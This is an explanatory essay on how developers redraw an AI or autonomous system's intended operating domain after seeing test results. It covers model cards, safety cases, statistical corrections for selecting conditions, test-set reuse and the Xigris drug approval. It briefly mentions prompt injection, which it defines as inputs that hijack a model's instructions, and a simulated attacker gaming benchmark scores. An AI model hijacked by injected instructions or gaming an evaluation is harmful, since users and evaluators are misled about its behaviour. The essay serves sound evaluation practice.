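# Choosing an AI system's intended operating domain after seeing its test results

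## What an operating domain is and when it may be changed after testing

An AI system's operating domain is the set of conditions, users and tasks for which its developer intends it to work. A driverless taxi's domain might cover particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather, while the domain of a program that reads medical scans might cover adult patients and one make of scanner. Developers usually write the domain down, and they often settle the wording after testing, when they already know where the system fails. Removing a condition in which the system fails at that point can be sound engineering, but it can also turn a failed test into a passed one without any change to the system.

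A hypothetical company builds a robot that delivers parcels along pavements, and advertises it for all weather. Before testing, the company decides that no more than 1 run in 100 may end in failure, meaning a collision or a breakdown that blocks the pavement. It then makes 1,000 test runs, 900 in dry weather and 100 in heavy rain. Six dry runs and 24 rainy ones fail, so the overall failure rate is 3 percent, three times the limit. The company then declares that the robot is a dry-weather robot. The robot now passes, because its failure rate on the dry runs alone is about 0.7 percent.

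### Where developers state the domain

The declared domain is the operating domain as stated in a permit, label, safety case, model card or public claim. It can differ from what the engineers had in mind. The robot's declared domain was all weather because that was the claim in its brochure, even if its designers doubted that the wheels could handle it.

Vehicle engineers have the most developed vocabulary for describing operating domains. Their term for a self-driving system is "operational design domain", and the usual definition comes from the engineering society SAE. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, gives it as the conditions in which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function", including limits of weather, geography, time of day and traffic. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of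 Autonomous Systems*, by Osborne and Hawkins, lists six definitions. One includes everything a vehicle can meet on the road, while another includes only the conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely. Under the second definition, no test could ever show a vehicle to be unsafe inside its domain, because if it failed in heavy rain, heavy rain would be outside the domain.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their policies for their most capable models. The main claim of a safety case includes the operating domain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments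 (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the University of York's current guidance, provides a template in which the developer claims that the system is sufficiently safe in its "defined autonomous operating context" and makes a separate claim about what happens outside it. For the robot, the claim about safe operation would include the words "in dry weather", and the evidence on rain would move to the claim about leaving the domain.

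A model card is a developer's document on a model's intended uses, excluded uses and test results. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record. Its "Intended Use" section lists the main uses, the main users and the uses that are out of scope, with entries such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps those three headings. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. Their format has fields for the model's date and version, but none for the date when the developer decided on the intended use.

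One of their own sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows why that gap matters. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and the card's "Intended Use" section includes the line "Particularly intended for younger audiences." Readers can see the bad result on the card, but they can't tell whether the makers had young users in mind from the start or wrote that line after seeing the error rates.

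European law has a near equivalent in an AI system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act defines this to include the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents, sales material and public statements. If an advertisement calls a robot all-weather, that claim would therefore be part of the robot's declared domain.

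### Why narrowing the domain is often right

Post-test narrowing, which means removing conditions from the declared domain after seeing test or field results, is often what a safety engineer ought to do. The robot's maker could instead try to fix the problem with rain, but that may take years or prove impossible. Selling the robot for all weather anyway would be plainly worse than excluding rain, and scrapping it would mean giving up a machine that works well on most days. Hawkins writes in *Defining the operating environment*, York's practical guidance on road vehicles, that further restrictions may be necessary where a developer cannot show sufficient safety within the defined conditions. He gives the examples of cameras, which can work poorly when bright sun strikes them at an angle, and of water or ice, which lengthens a vehicle's stopping distance.

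Researchers at York go further and expect the domain to change during development, and Hawkins and colleagues write that a first version may need to grow or shrink in the light of later work. Osborne and Hawkins refined a domain in this way for a real robot that carries small packages around an office. They began with a rough description of the building's rooms, corridors, stairs and lift. A hazard analysis then identified objects that the sensors might miss, so the team tested the sensors in a laboratory on a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container, varying the brightness, colour and angle of the light. No single sensor detected all three objects in all lighting. From this the team worked out which sensors the robot needs in the dark, and which combinations of darkness and equipment failure would put it outside its domain. They could hardly have specified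 those limits beforehand, and they argue that trying to list every detail in advance gives the analyst too much information, most of it irrelevant to safety.

Reasoning backwards from test results is open to a serious objection. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, warn of "paper safety", where writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the developer has already decided. They are criticizing frontier AI safety cases that developers write after building the model and that rest mainly on testing having found no problem. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the argument. The same criticism applies to a maker that calls its robot a dry-weather robot merely because the tests in dry weather went well.

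The two cases seem to differ in whether the maker can explain the failure. If the robot fails because drops cover its camera, spray from a passing lorry will also blind it on a sunny day. If it fails because its wheels slip, the pavement stays dangerous for an hour after the rain stops. Osborne and Hawkins argue that monitoring should look for the covered sensor or the lost grip, because rainfall is only one cause of either. A maker that knows the cause of the failure can draw the boundary in the right place, which may well not be "dry weather".

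### Three questions about a narrower domain

*Was the narrower domain tested afresh?* A fresh test uses data that played no part in choosing the domain. Suppose the robot's maker skips it and relies on the 900 dry runs it already has. If the maker excluded only rain, the error in the estimated failure rate is probably small, since rain is an obvious category with a plausible physical effect. But if it also checked its results for hills, gravel, dusk and the end of the school day, and dropped every condition with a bad count, some of those counts would have been bad luck. The remaining runs would partly be the ones that happened to go well, so the estimated failure rate would be too low, and buyers would overestimate how well the robot works in the conditions it is sold for.

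An irregular domain does not prove that developers picked it to fit the test results. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector that is valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85 because its training data covered only those ages, a reason that does not depend on the test results. York's guidance is less definite about the need for fresh data than about the other points. Osborne and Hawkins want developers to reassess every part of the definition when one part changes, but Hawkins leaves open whether the test runs that exposed a limit can also serve as evidence for the remaining domain.

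*Is it enforced?* Enforcement means whatever keeps the system from being used outside its declared domain, such as a geofence, an access control or a legal bar. Suppose the maker does nothing more than print "dry weather only" on the box, and shops keep sending the robot out in the rain, or rain starts partway through a run. If one run in ten is still in heavy rain, as in the test, 3 percent of all runs will still fail. The 0.7 percent failure rate remains correct for dry runs, but people on the pavement face the same risk as before.

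Under the guidance, a vehicle's developer must show that the vehicle is safe within the conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a driver. Detection can be difficult. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose domain has a maximum intensity of rain, but which can sense rain only through its automatic wipers. The developer treats the wipers' rapid setting as the limit, which is acceptable because that setting comes on before the rain reaches the true limit. Reaching a safe state can also be difficult. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise again, but a car has no control over extreme weather. The delivery robot would need somewhere to pull in and wait.

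*Are the change and the failed results disclosed?* Suppose the maker has done everything else properly. It has made 900 new dry runs and fitted a sensor that brings the robot home when rain starts, but it publishes only the new figures. The robot is as safe as the maker claims. Yet a city official who reads "dry weather only" can't tell whether the robot was never tested in rain or failed 24 times in 100. A shop owner may assume the limit is only legal caution and switch the sensor off on a wet evening. Leaving out the change and the failed results misleads people about the robot's safety in rain and hides that the company missed its own target.

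Some forms of disclosure tell the reader little. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a "Scope" entry in model cards to exclude known problems that the producer has no intention or ability to fix. Its example is a language model with no protections, for which "prompt injections", inputs that hijack the model's instructions, are out of scope. Such an entry discloses the weakness but gives no failure rate. Hawkins and colleagues ask for more in one respect, a log of every problem that arose in verification and how the team fixed it, but the log serves as evidence in the safety case and a buyer may never see it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing beyond the expected users, so that a model for a workplace would also be tested with children and elderly people. For the robot, that would mean continuing to test in the rain, and publishing the results, after rain has been removed from the domain.

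### Four changes that look alike

*Excluding a condition* shrinks the domain, as when the company dropped heavy rain. The robot stays the same, so the earlier tests in dry weather at least used the robot the company is selling.

*Changing a setting* alters the machine. Suppose the robot brakes when its software estimates the chance of an obstacle at above 50 percent, and the company lowers this threshold to 30 percent. The robot will hit fewer things in the rain, but it will also stop for more shadows, even in dry weather. None of the 1,000 runs shows how it now behaves, so the company needs new results across the whole domain, including the parts where nothing had gone wrong. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues want a model card to give the threshold and the reason for choosing it. It can be unclear whether a change is to a setting or a condition. When a self-driving car meets emergency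 roadworks, Hawkins and colleagues count a lower speed limit as narrowing the domain, but they count restricting the car to lane-keeping, with the driver doing the rest, as reducing its capability.

*Restricting who may use the system* keeps rain in the domain but gives people part of the work. The company might sell only to firms with a trained attendant who watches by video and takes over when the robot struggles. The evidence must then cover the robot and the attendant together. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking over from the automation. An attendant would have less time than that if the robot were sliding towards a kerb. Hawkins and colleagues also note that people are generally poor at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention.

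*Reinterpreting what a claim covered* means saying after the test that the claim had a different meaning all along, without changing anything about the robot or its users. For example, the company announces that "all weather" had always referred to heat and cold, so the rain runs were never a fair test. Only what the company wrote before the test can settle whether that is true, and vague wording helps the company. A locked domain, which is fixed and dated before testing and can be changed only through a recorded procedure, leaves much less room for reinterpretation.

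### The likeness to changing a hypothesis

Narrowing a domain after testing closely resembles a research practice that Kerr, in *HARKing* (1998), named "hypothesizing after the results are known". Researchers who do this present an explanation they formed after seeing the data as if they had predicted the results. In the example in FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing*, a researcher analyses subgroups, finds an effect in one of them, and writes an introduction that predicts it. The robot's dry-weather domain corresponds to that subgroup. Rubin's *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017) combines six surveys, mostly of psychologists, in which an average of 43 percent of respondents admitted to the practice. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) applies the term to developers who choose their dataset or performance measure after the fact, and recommends stating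 clear hypotheses in advance to guard against "moving goalposts" in deployed models. Preregistration formalizes that advice by recording the domain, tests and pass criteria with a third party before the results are known.

The similarity is limited because the robot's maker can make its dry-weather claim largely true by keeping the robot indoors when it rains, whereas a psychologist cannot make a hypothesis true by deciding that it is.

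Not everyone agrees that the scientific practice is always harmful. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Mark Rubin imagines a markswoman, Jane, who misses her target in a strong crosswind. She paints a new target around the bullet hole and tells her friends that she is a good shot who cannot adjust for wind, and that she knew the bullet would land there. She is lying about when she thought of this explanation, but her friends can still judge it on its merits because they know she trained indoors and can calculate where the wind would have carried the bullet. They would also want to see her shoot again on windy and calm days. Rubin's defence depends on Jane telling the truth about which target she aimed at, and a robot maker withholds the equivalent information when it leaves out its 100 rainy runs.

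## How much leaving out the bad conditions flatters a test result

When a developer drops the conditions that went badly, the reported failure rate for the remaining conditions tends to be too low, and statistical methods can estimate by how much. The error is largest when each condition had only a few tests and the developer was free to drop any condition. It can be close to zero if the dropped conditions really were harder than the rest.

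### Dropping the worst five of twenty

Suppose a system fails 5 percent of the time in each of 20 conditions. A developer who runs 100 tests in each condition can expect about 100 failures in the 2,000 tests. By chance, some conditions will have two or three failures and others eight or nine, and the five worst will have about 39 in total. If the developer drops those five, about 61 failures remain in 1,500 tests, so the observed failure rate is 4.1 percent, even though the true rate in the remaining 15 conditions is still 5 percent.

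Smaller tests make the error worse. With 20 tests per condition, the developer expects only one failure in each, and one extra failure by chance adds 5 percentage points to a condition's failure rate. The five worst conditions then average 2.25 failures each, an apparent rate of 11 percent. Without them, a little under 9 failures remain on average in 300 tests, a rate of 2.9 percent. Leaving them out cuts the reported failure rate by about two-fifths without any change to the system.

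If the developer repeated all the tests, the rate for the 15 kept conditions would rise to about 5 percent and the rate for the five dropped ones would fall to about 5 percent. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Francis Galton first described the effect more than a century ago, when he found that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. The 20 conditions are an example of the simplest case, described in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, in which measurements differ only by chance and the next one should, on average, return all the way to the mean.

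The paper on health care warns that people can easily mistake this effect for the result of a programme if they have no equivalent comparison group. An engineering team could make the same mistake if it spent a month working on the five worst conditions and then retested them. The failure rate in those conditions would fall from nearly 8 percent to 5 percent even if the work had achieved nothing.

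Picking the best model from an AI leaderboard inflates its score in the same way as picking the best conditions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2 percent, and the researchers estimate that 0.9 points of this came from luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their method, they ranked models on a random half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points. They also prove that, among equally good models, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

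### No failures in 900 runs

Suppose a system that rarely fails makes 1,000 runs, 100 in each of ten conditions, and fails three times, always in rain. The developer drops rain from the intended operating domain and reports no failures in 900 runs.

A clean record over 900 runs doesn't mean the failure rate is zero, so a careful developer would state an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of 900 clean runs is (1 − p)^900. This falls to 5 percent when p is 0.33 percent, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.33 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing this kind of bound in 1983. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 clean trials bound the failure rate below 10 percent, 299 below 1 percent and 2,995 below 0.1 percent,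 but the trials must be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

The calculation also assumes that the developer had chosen the dry domain beforehand. But if the three failures had all happened on hills, it would have dropped hills instead. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.33 percent in all ten conditions. A developer that had excluded rain from the start would have a 5 percent chance of seeing 900 clean runs. A developer that can drop any one condition would have about an 18 percent chance, because it gets 900 clean runs whenever there are no failures or all of them fall in a single condition. Its bound would therefore be wrong more than three times as often as intended.

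The correction starts from a list of every domain that the developer could have ended up claiming. Call the number of domains on the list K. The developer calculates a bound for each of them, but allows each bound only a 0.05/K chance of being wrong, instead of 0.05. The chance that any of the K bounds is wrong is then at most K × 0.05/K, or 5 percent, so the bound for the chosen domain is reliable however the developer chose it. For a domain with n clean runs, the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05/K. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), and solving for p gives:

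upper bound = ln(K/0.05) / n

If the developer could drop at most one condition, K is 11, counting the whole domain and the ten versions that each leave out one condition. If it could drop any combination of conditions except all ten, K is 2^10 − 1, or 1,023.

| What the developer could have claimed | K | Upper bound after 900 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the domain without rain | 1 | 0.33% |
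| The whole domain, or one fallback domain listed before testing | 2 | 0.41% |
| The whole domain, or any nine of the ten conditions | 11 | 0.60% |
| Any set of conditions | 1,023 | 1.10% |

A developer that had committed to all ten conditions, including rain, could have claimed an upper bound of 0.77 percent despite its three failures. If the developer is instead completely free to choose its conditions after seeing the results, dropping rain leaves it with a weaker guarantee than that.

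Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests it for software that reads financial documents and must pass several tests at once, with the split of the 5 percent decided in advance. The correction is cautious because the 11 domains share most of their runs, so it partly counts the same bad luck several times. If the failure rate is the same in all ten conditions, an exact calculation for the developer that can drop one condition gives 0.50 percent, compared with 0.60 percent under the correction.

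K is harder to establish than n. The developer may sincerely believe that rain is the only condition it would ever have dropped, but an outsider cannot check this. K also depends on how finely the developer divides its results into conditions. Twenty conditions instead of ten would make K more than a million, although the bound would rise only to 1.87 percent because it depends on the logarithm of K.

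### When the conditions really differ

If all ten conditions were equally risky, all three failures would fall in the same condition only about 1 time in 100. So rain is probably riskier than the others, and leaving it out probably does make the system safer. The corrected bound is consistent with this and limits only what the developer can claim about the other nine conditions.

The delivery robot almost certainly does worse in rain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the overall failure rate as the rate inside the domain times the share of use inside it, plus the rate outside times the share of use outside. Rain contributes 2.4 percentage points of the robot's 3% overall failure rate, and enforcing the dry-weather limit would remove them.

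Dropping the worst conditions is also less misleading when failure rates really differ between conditions. If five of the 20 conditions in the earlier example have a true failure rate of 25 percent and the other 15 have a rate of 5 percent, the overall rate is 10 percent. With 100 tests per condition, the five bad conditions will average 25 failures each, and few of the others will have more than 10, so the developer will almost certainly drop the right five. The remaining conditions will then show a failure rate of about 5 percent, which is their true rate.

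A fresh test of the kept conditions separates luck from real improvement. If their failure rate rises, the increase shows how much luck lowered it in the first test. Any remaining improvement over the original, wider domain is real.

| Example | All 20 conditions | 15 kept, same data | 15 kept, fresh test | Luck | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal conditions, 100 tests each | 5% | 4.1% | 5% | 0.9 points | None |
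| Equal conditions, 20 tests each | 5% | 2.9% | 5% | 2.1 points | None |
| Five truly bad conditions, 100 tests each | 10% | 5% | 5% | None | 5 points |

Large gains take fewer runs to confirm than small ones. A developer that wants an 80 percent chance of confirming a fall from 10 to 5 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, needs about 180 fresh runs. Confirming a fall from 5 to 4.1 percent by the same standard takes about 3,400, more than the entire original test. The runs must also represent the narrower domain properly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists as its first requirement that test cases cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

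For the system that failed only in rain, a fresh test means another 900 runs in dry weather. If none fails, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most 0.33 percent with no correction. One failure would raise the requirement to about 1,400 runs, and even a system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 59 percent chance of failing at least once in 900. The developer could instead make the original test larger and accept the correction. Supporting the same claim would then take about 1,620 runs without a failure if the developer could have dropped one condition, and about 2,980 if it could have dropped any set of conditions. A fresh test is therefore the better choice for a developer that could have picked from many domains, and less clearly so for one that considered only a few.

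Neither method helps much with very rare failures. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers in a safety test of 520 prompts, and asks whether its true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000 or half that. The clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it only slightly favours the lower rate. A developer that drops a condition because of a one-in-a-million accident can't show by ordinary testing that the remaining conditions are safer, and has to rely on an explanation of the accident.

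### Conclusions about something chosen from the data

The corrected bound is a simple case of post-selection inference, the part of statistics that deals with conclusions about something the analyst chose by looking at the data. Classical methods assume what Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) call "a wall of separation" between the choice and the analysis. Their paper, *Valid post-selection inference*, is about regression, where analysts often choose which variables to include through a mixture of formal procedures, glances at plots and afterthoughts about what a variable costs to collect. Their solution is to widen the margin of error until it covers every possible selection of variables at once, so it holds however the analyst chose.

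This approach has a considerable advantage for operating domains because outsiders seldom know why a developer dropped a condition, and here they need to know only which conditions it could have dropped. But a developer that considered only one or two domains is penalized for hundreds it never considered.

Another approach is to work out what results to expect given that this particular candidate came out best. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a method of this kind by Andrews and colleagues. It works well when one candidate is clearly ahead, but when the best ones perform about equally, as twenty equally good conditions would, the margin of error can become infinite. Andrews and colleagues therefore combine it with a cautious interval that is valid for all candidates at once. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the combined method is reliable on average over all the choices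 an analyst might make, but no longer for each particular choice.

The same problem arises in clinical trials, where a drug may seem to work only in some patients. Regulators once approved a sepsis drug only for the sickest patients, for example. When analysts use the trial data to find such a subgroup, the estimated effect is too extreme and the usual confidence interval is too narrow, according to *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026). In *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials*, Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2025) quote the statisticians Senn and Harrell, who compare this practice to a gambler writing "first past the post" on the betting slip instead of naming a horse, and so winning whatever the result.

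Müller and colleagues nevertheless think that analysts can choose a subgroup from the data and still make a firm claim about it. In one of their examples, which is close to an operating domain, a drug company wants to identify patients whose risk of a side effect is so low that they need no monitoring after a dose. Their methods select a group and give, for example, 95 percent confidence that every patient in it meets the safety threshold. That is a stronger claim than a good average, which is possible even when a few patients are at high risk. The methods require an assumption about how risk varies, such as that it only rises with age. They report that without any such assumption, a method that limits errors for continuous measurements will often select almost nobody.

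The standard solution that requires few assumptions is to split the data, using one part to choose the domain and the other to test it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this repeatedly for language models whose developers have tried many prompts. In each split, it uses one part of the questions to compare a fixed shortlist of prompts and the other part to score the result. In its experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. But splitting leaves less data for each step, and Müller and colleagues note that if the chosen subgroup fails at the second stage, the analyst is left with nothing.

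*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) describes a method that wastes less data than splitting. The analyst starts with the whole domain and cuts pieces off it. The analyst may look at results only in the pieces already cut off, and can use them to decide what to cut next. Because the results inside the remaining domain did not influence its shape, they are as good as results from a fresh test. In one simulated trial with 1,500 participants, the best result from this method was 38 percent better than the best from splitting, on a measure that combines the size of the subgroup with its average benefit.

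The method would have made a real difference for the system that failed three times in rain. Suppose the developer had excluded rain before opening any results, because of what it knew about cameras and wet roads, and had then tested only the remaining domain. The 900 clean runs would have supported the uncorrected bound of 0.33 percent. A developer that drops rain after looking at all ten conditions has the same runs and the same domain, but can claim only 0.60 percent at best. The method can't lower that bound afterwards, and the developer can never restore a condition it has dropped.

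### Using the same test again

If a system fails a fresh test, and the developer then drops another condition and rescores the same data, the test is no longer fresh. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that reusing a held-back test set can easily produce results that fit only that set, and offered an algorithm for reusing one safely. The danger is greater when earlier results influence later choices. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), the largest error in the test scores of k candidates fixed in advance grows in proportion to √(log k / n), where n is the size of the test set. If each candidate can depend on the results of earlier ones, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). For 100 candidates, ignoring constants, the possible error is nearly five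 times as large.

In practice, reusing test sets has done less damage than this worst case. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that developers had used for years, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the first and 11 to 14 percent on the second. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that these falls came largely from differences between the old and new pictures, not from reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) also cites a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little sign of serious overfitting. One explanation is that developers mostly react to clear improvements on the best score so far, so they learn little about the test set's quirks.

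Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when there are many ways to be best. They let users weight the parts of a benchmark as they like and simulated an attacker that exploits the published scores. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it reached an undeserved first place in 49 percent of trials on average. The figure was 95 percent when it saw the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But a developer that can choose its domain has much the same freedom as these users, because dropping a condition amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The good record of single-score benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that developers can safely reuse a test set with results broken down by condition.

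### Drawing the domain from collected data

A developer can also define a domain from data without looking at failures. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center, which they describe in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They intend it for systems whose conditions are too complicated for experts to list in full. The method treats each record of past operation as a point, with a value for each measurement, such as altitude or speed.

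The method first sets some of the records aside. It places a bell-shaped curve around each of the others, with a height of 1 at the recorded point that falls towards 0 with distance. The curves are wide where points lie close together and narrow around isolated ones. Any new condition gets a score between 0 and 1, calculated as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the heights of the curves at that point. One nearby record is enough for a high score. If the developer has labelled some records as outside the domain, the method shrinks the curves near them until those records score below a set limit.

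The records set aside determine how high a condition must score to count as inside the domain. Suppose there are 99 of them, and the developer accepts a 10 percent chance of wrongly excluding a condition like those on record. The method ranks the scores and uses the tenth lowest as the cut-off. A new record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking once it is added, so its chance of falling below the cut-off is at most 10 percent. Like a fresh test, this calibration works because the 99 records were not used to shape the curves. In simulations with a 10 percent target, the rate of wrong exclusions was between 9.9 and 10.4 percent.

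Christensen and colleagues tried the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. They already knew the correct domain for each part. More than 99 percent of the test points the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But with the calibrated cut-off, it found only 59 percent of the points that belonged in the vertical domain and 46 percent of those in the horizontal one, because the recorded flights never reached large parts of either domain.

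The calibration limits only the risk of leaving out familiar conditions. The resulting domain shows, in the paper's words, "where operational data are dense, not which operating conditions are safe". For the delivery robot, the method would probably keep heavy rain despite the failures, because the maker has many rainy runs on record. It would leave out snow because nobody had tried it. The tumour detector limited to the ages in its training data also has this kind of domain. Such a domain still needs a safety test, but its boundary does not inflate the test result, because failures did not affect where it was drawn. A developer who draws the boundary around the conditions in which the system passed needs the corrected bound or a fresh test.

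The labels could blur this distinction, because Christensen and colleagues let the developer decide which records lie outside the domain. If the robot's maker gave that label to its failed runs, the method would exclude a small region around each failure from the domain. The calibration would not reveal this, because the records set aside for it would all come from successful runs.

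## A sepsis drug approved only for the sickest patients

In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved drotrecogin alfa (activated), which Eli Lilly sold as Xigris, for severe sepsis, an infection that leads to organ failure. The drug's trial had been successful, but the FDA approved it only for the kind of patient who seemed to have benefited. Ten years later, a new trial showed no benefit in such patients either. A drug's label states whom the drug is for. This statement, called the "indication", is the drug's declared domain, and the conditions within that domain are kinds of patient.

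### The trial and the severity score

Xigris is a manufactured form of activated protein C, which the body makes to limit clotting and inflammation. *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis* (Bernard, Vincent and colleagues, 2001) reported the main trial, PROWESS, which ran at 164 centres in 11 countries. Within 28 days, 210 of the 850 patients on the drug died (24.7 percent), compared with 259 of the 840 on placebo (30.8 percent). The drug saved one life for every 16 patients treated and caused one extra serious bleed for every 66. The researchers had planned to enrol 2,280 patients but stopped early because the difference in deaths had passed a limit they had set in advance.

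The trial measured how ill each patient was with APACHE II, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs and blood tests, age and severe chronic illness. It runs from 0 to 71, and a higher score means a greater risk of death. The trial's analysis plan divided patients into four bands by score. *Questions for AIDAC*, a paper the FDA wrote for its advisory committee on anti-infective drugs, gives the deaths in each band. In the lowest, 15 percent of patients died on the drug and 12 percent on placebo, while the two highest bands showed clear benefits. A table from the Cleveland Clinic combines the bands into two halves. Below a score of 25, 19 percent died in both groups. At 25 and above, 31 percent died on the drug and 44 percent on placebo. If that pattern was real, leaving out the milder half would double the benefit to about one life saved for every eight patients treated, and the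 patients left out would lose no benefit.

Bernard and colleagues had described the effect as consistent across subgroups, including those based on APACHE II, without printing the figures. They counted a subgroup as consistent if its margin of error included the result for the whole trial. For the lowest band, the margin of error for the risk of death on the drug ran from 0.78 to 2.02 times the risk on placebo. The figure for the whole trial was about 0.8, so the band narrowly passed even though more of its patients died on the drug than on placebo. Small subgroups have wide margins of error, which makes this check easy to pass.

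### What was in the protocol

The severity bands were part of the trial's plan from the start, but apparently not as a fallback domain to which the drug could be restricted. According to the FDA's *Clinical Review*, the original protocol adjusted the main analysis for APACHE II band, and the paper for the advisers describes the subgroups as "prospectively defined". Yet in October 2001, with the results in hand, the FDA was still asking its advisers whether to limit the drug to patients with a poorer prognosis and, if so, "how might the indicated population be described?"

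Severity was only one of several possible boundaries. The FDA asked the same advisers about limiting the drug to patients with laboratory signs of widespread clotting. Its reviewers saw smaller benefits in patients under 50, in those with fewer than two failing organs and in those taking low doses of heparin, a blood thinner. European regulators, using the same trial, later chose patients with multiple organ failure. The evidence that the drug's benefit depended on severity was moderate. If the drug had worked equally well in all four severity bands, differences at least as large as those observed would have appeared by chance about 1 time in 11.

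Lilly did not propose this narrowing. It was seeking approval for severe sepsis in general, as Huggett (2001) reported in the trade publication BioWorld. The FDA restricted a drug that had succeeded in its overall trial, which is more innocent than a developer dropping conditions to rescue a failed test. The statistical problem is much the same, though, because the FDA still approved the drug for the patients with the best results.

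### The change halfway through

Lilly had already narrowed the trial once, in June 1999, when it amended the protocol to keep out more patients who were likely to die of something other than sepsis. The new rules excluded patients who had received certain transplants, who were about to die, or whose families had not committed to aggressive treatment. Two months later the company changed how it manufactured the drug.

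The results improved afterwards. Among the 720 patients enrolled under the original rules, 28 percent died on the drug and 30 percent on placebo. Among the 970 enrolled under the amended rules, the figures were 22 and 31 percent. Someone who knew only those numbers might reasonably suspect that Lilly had excluded the patients the drug was failing to help.

The FDA's reviewers checked this and found 81 patients from the first period whom the amended rules would have excluded. In that group, 34 percent died on the drug and 43 percent on placebo, a better result than among the patients the new rules would have kept, so excluding such patients could not explain the improvement. The timing also counts in Lilly's favour, because the first planned look at the results was due only after 760 patients. The reviewers also found no difference between the old and new versions of the drug, although they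 could not rule out one that their tests had missed.

The two periods differ most among the mildest cases, and this bears directly on the population the FDA chose.

| APACHE II score | Whole trial, drug / placebo | Original rules, drug / placebo | Amended rules, drug / placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–19 | 15% / 12% | 23% / 10% | 10% / 14% |
| 20–24 | 22% / 26% | 26% / 27% | 19% / 25% |
| 25–29 | 24% / 36% | 21% / 30% | 25% / 40% |
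| 30–53 | 38% / 49% | 42% / 51% | 35% / 47% |

After the trial's rules were amended, patients on Xigris did better than those on placebo in all four severity bands. The apparent harm to the mildest cases came entirely from the period before the change, when 21 of 92 such patients given the drug died, compared with 9 of 93 given placebo. Those 30 deaths were much of the evidence for leaving milder patients out. The FDA reviewers acknowledged that the result could be due to chance but thought it striking enough to require further study of lower-risk patients.

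### A split vote and a narrower approval

The advisers voted 10 to 10 on 16 October 2001. According to CNNMoney's *Lilly falls on Xigris split* (2001), some of them wanted a new study because of the mid-trial change and the deaths of four patients who had bled after taking the drug. BioCentury's *FDA panel split on Xigris* reported that several votes were ambiguous and that only eight of those in favour were firm. William Macias, medical director of Lilly's Xigris team, said in a statement that the questions about the amendment were a surprise because the FDA had not raised them in the list it gave the committee. In the first question on that list, however, the FDA asked for comment on "the implications of the modified criteria".

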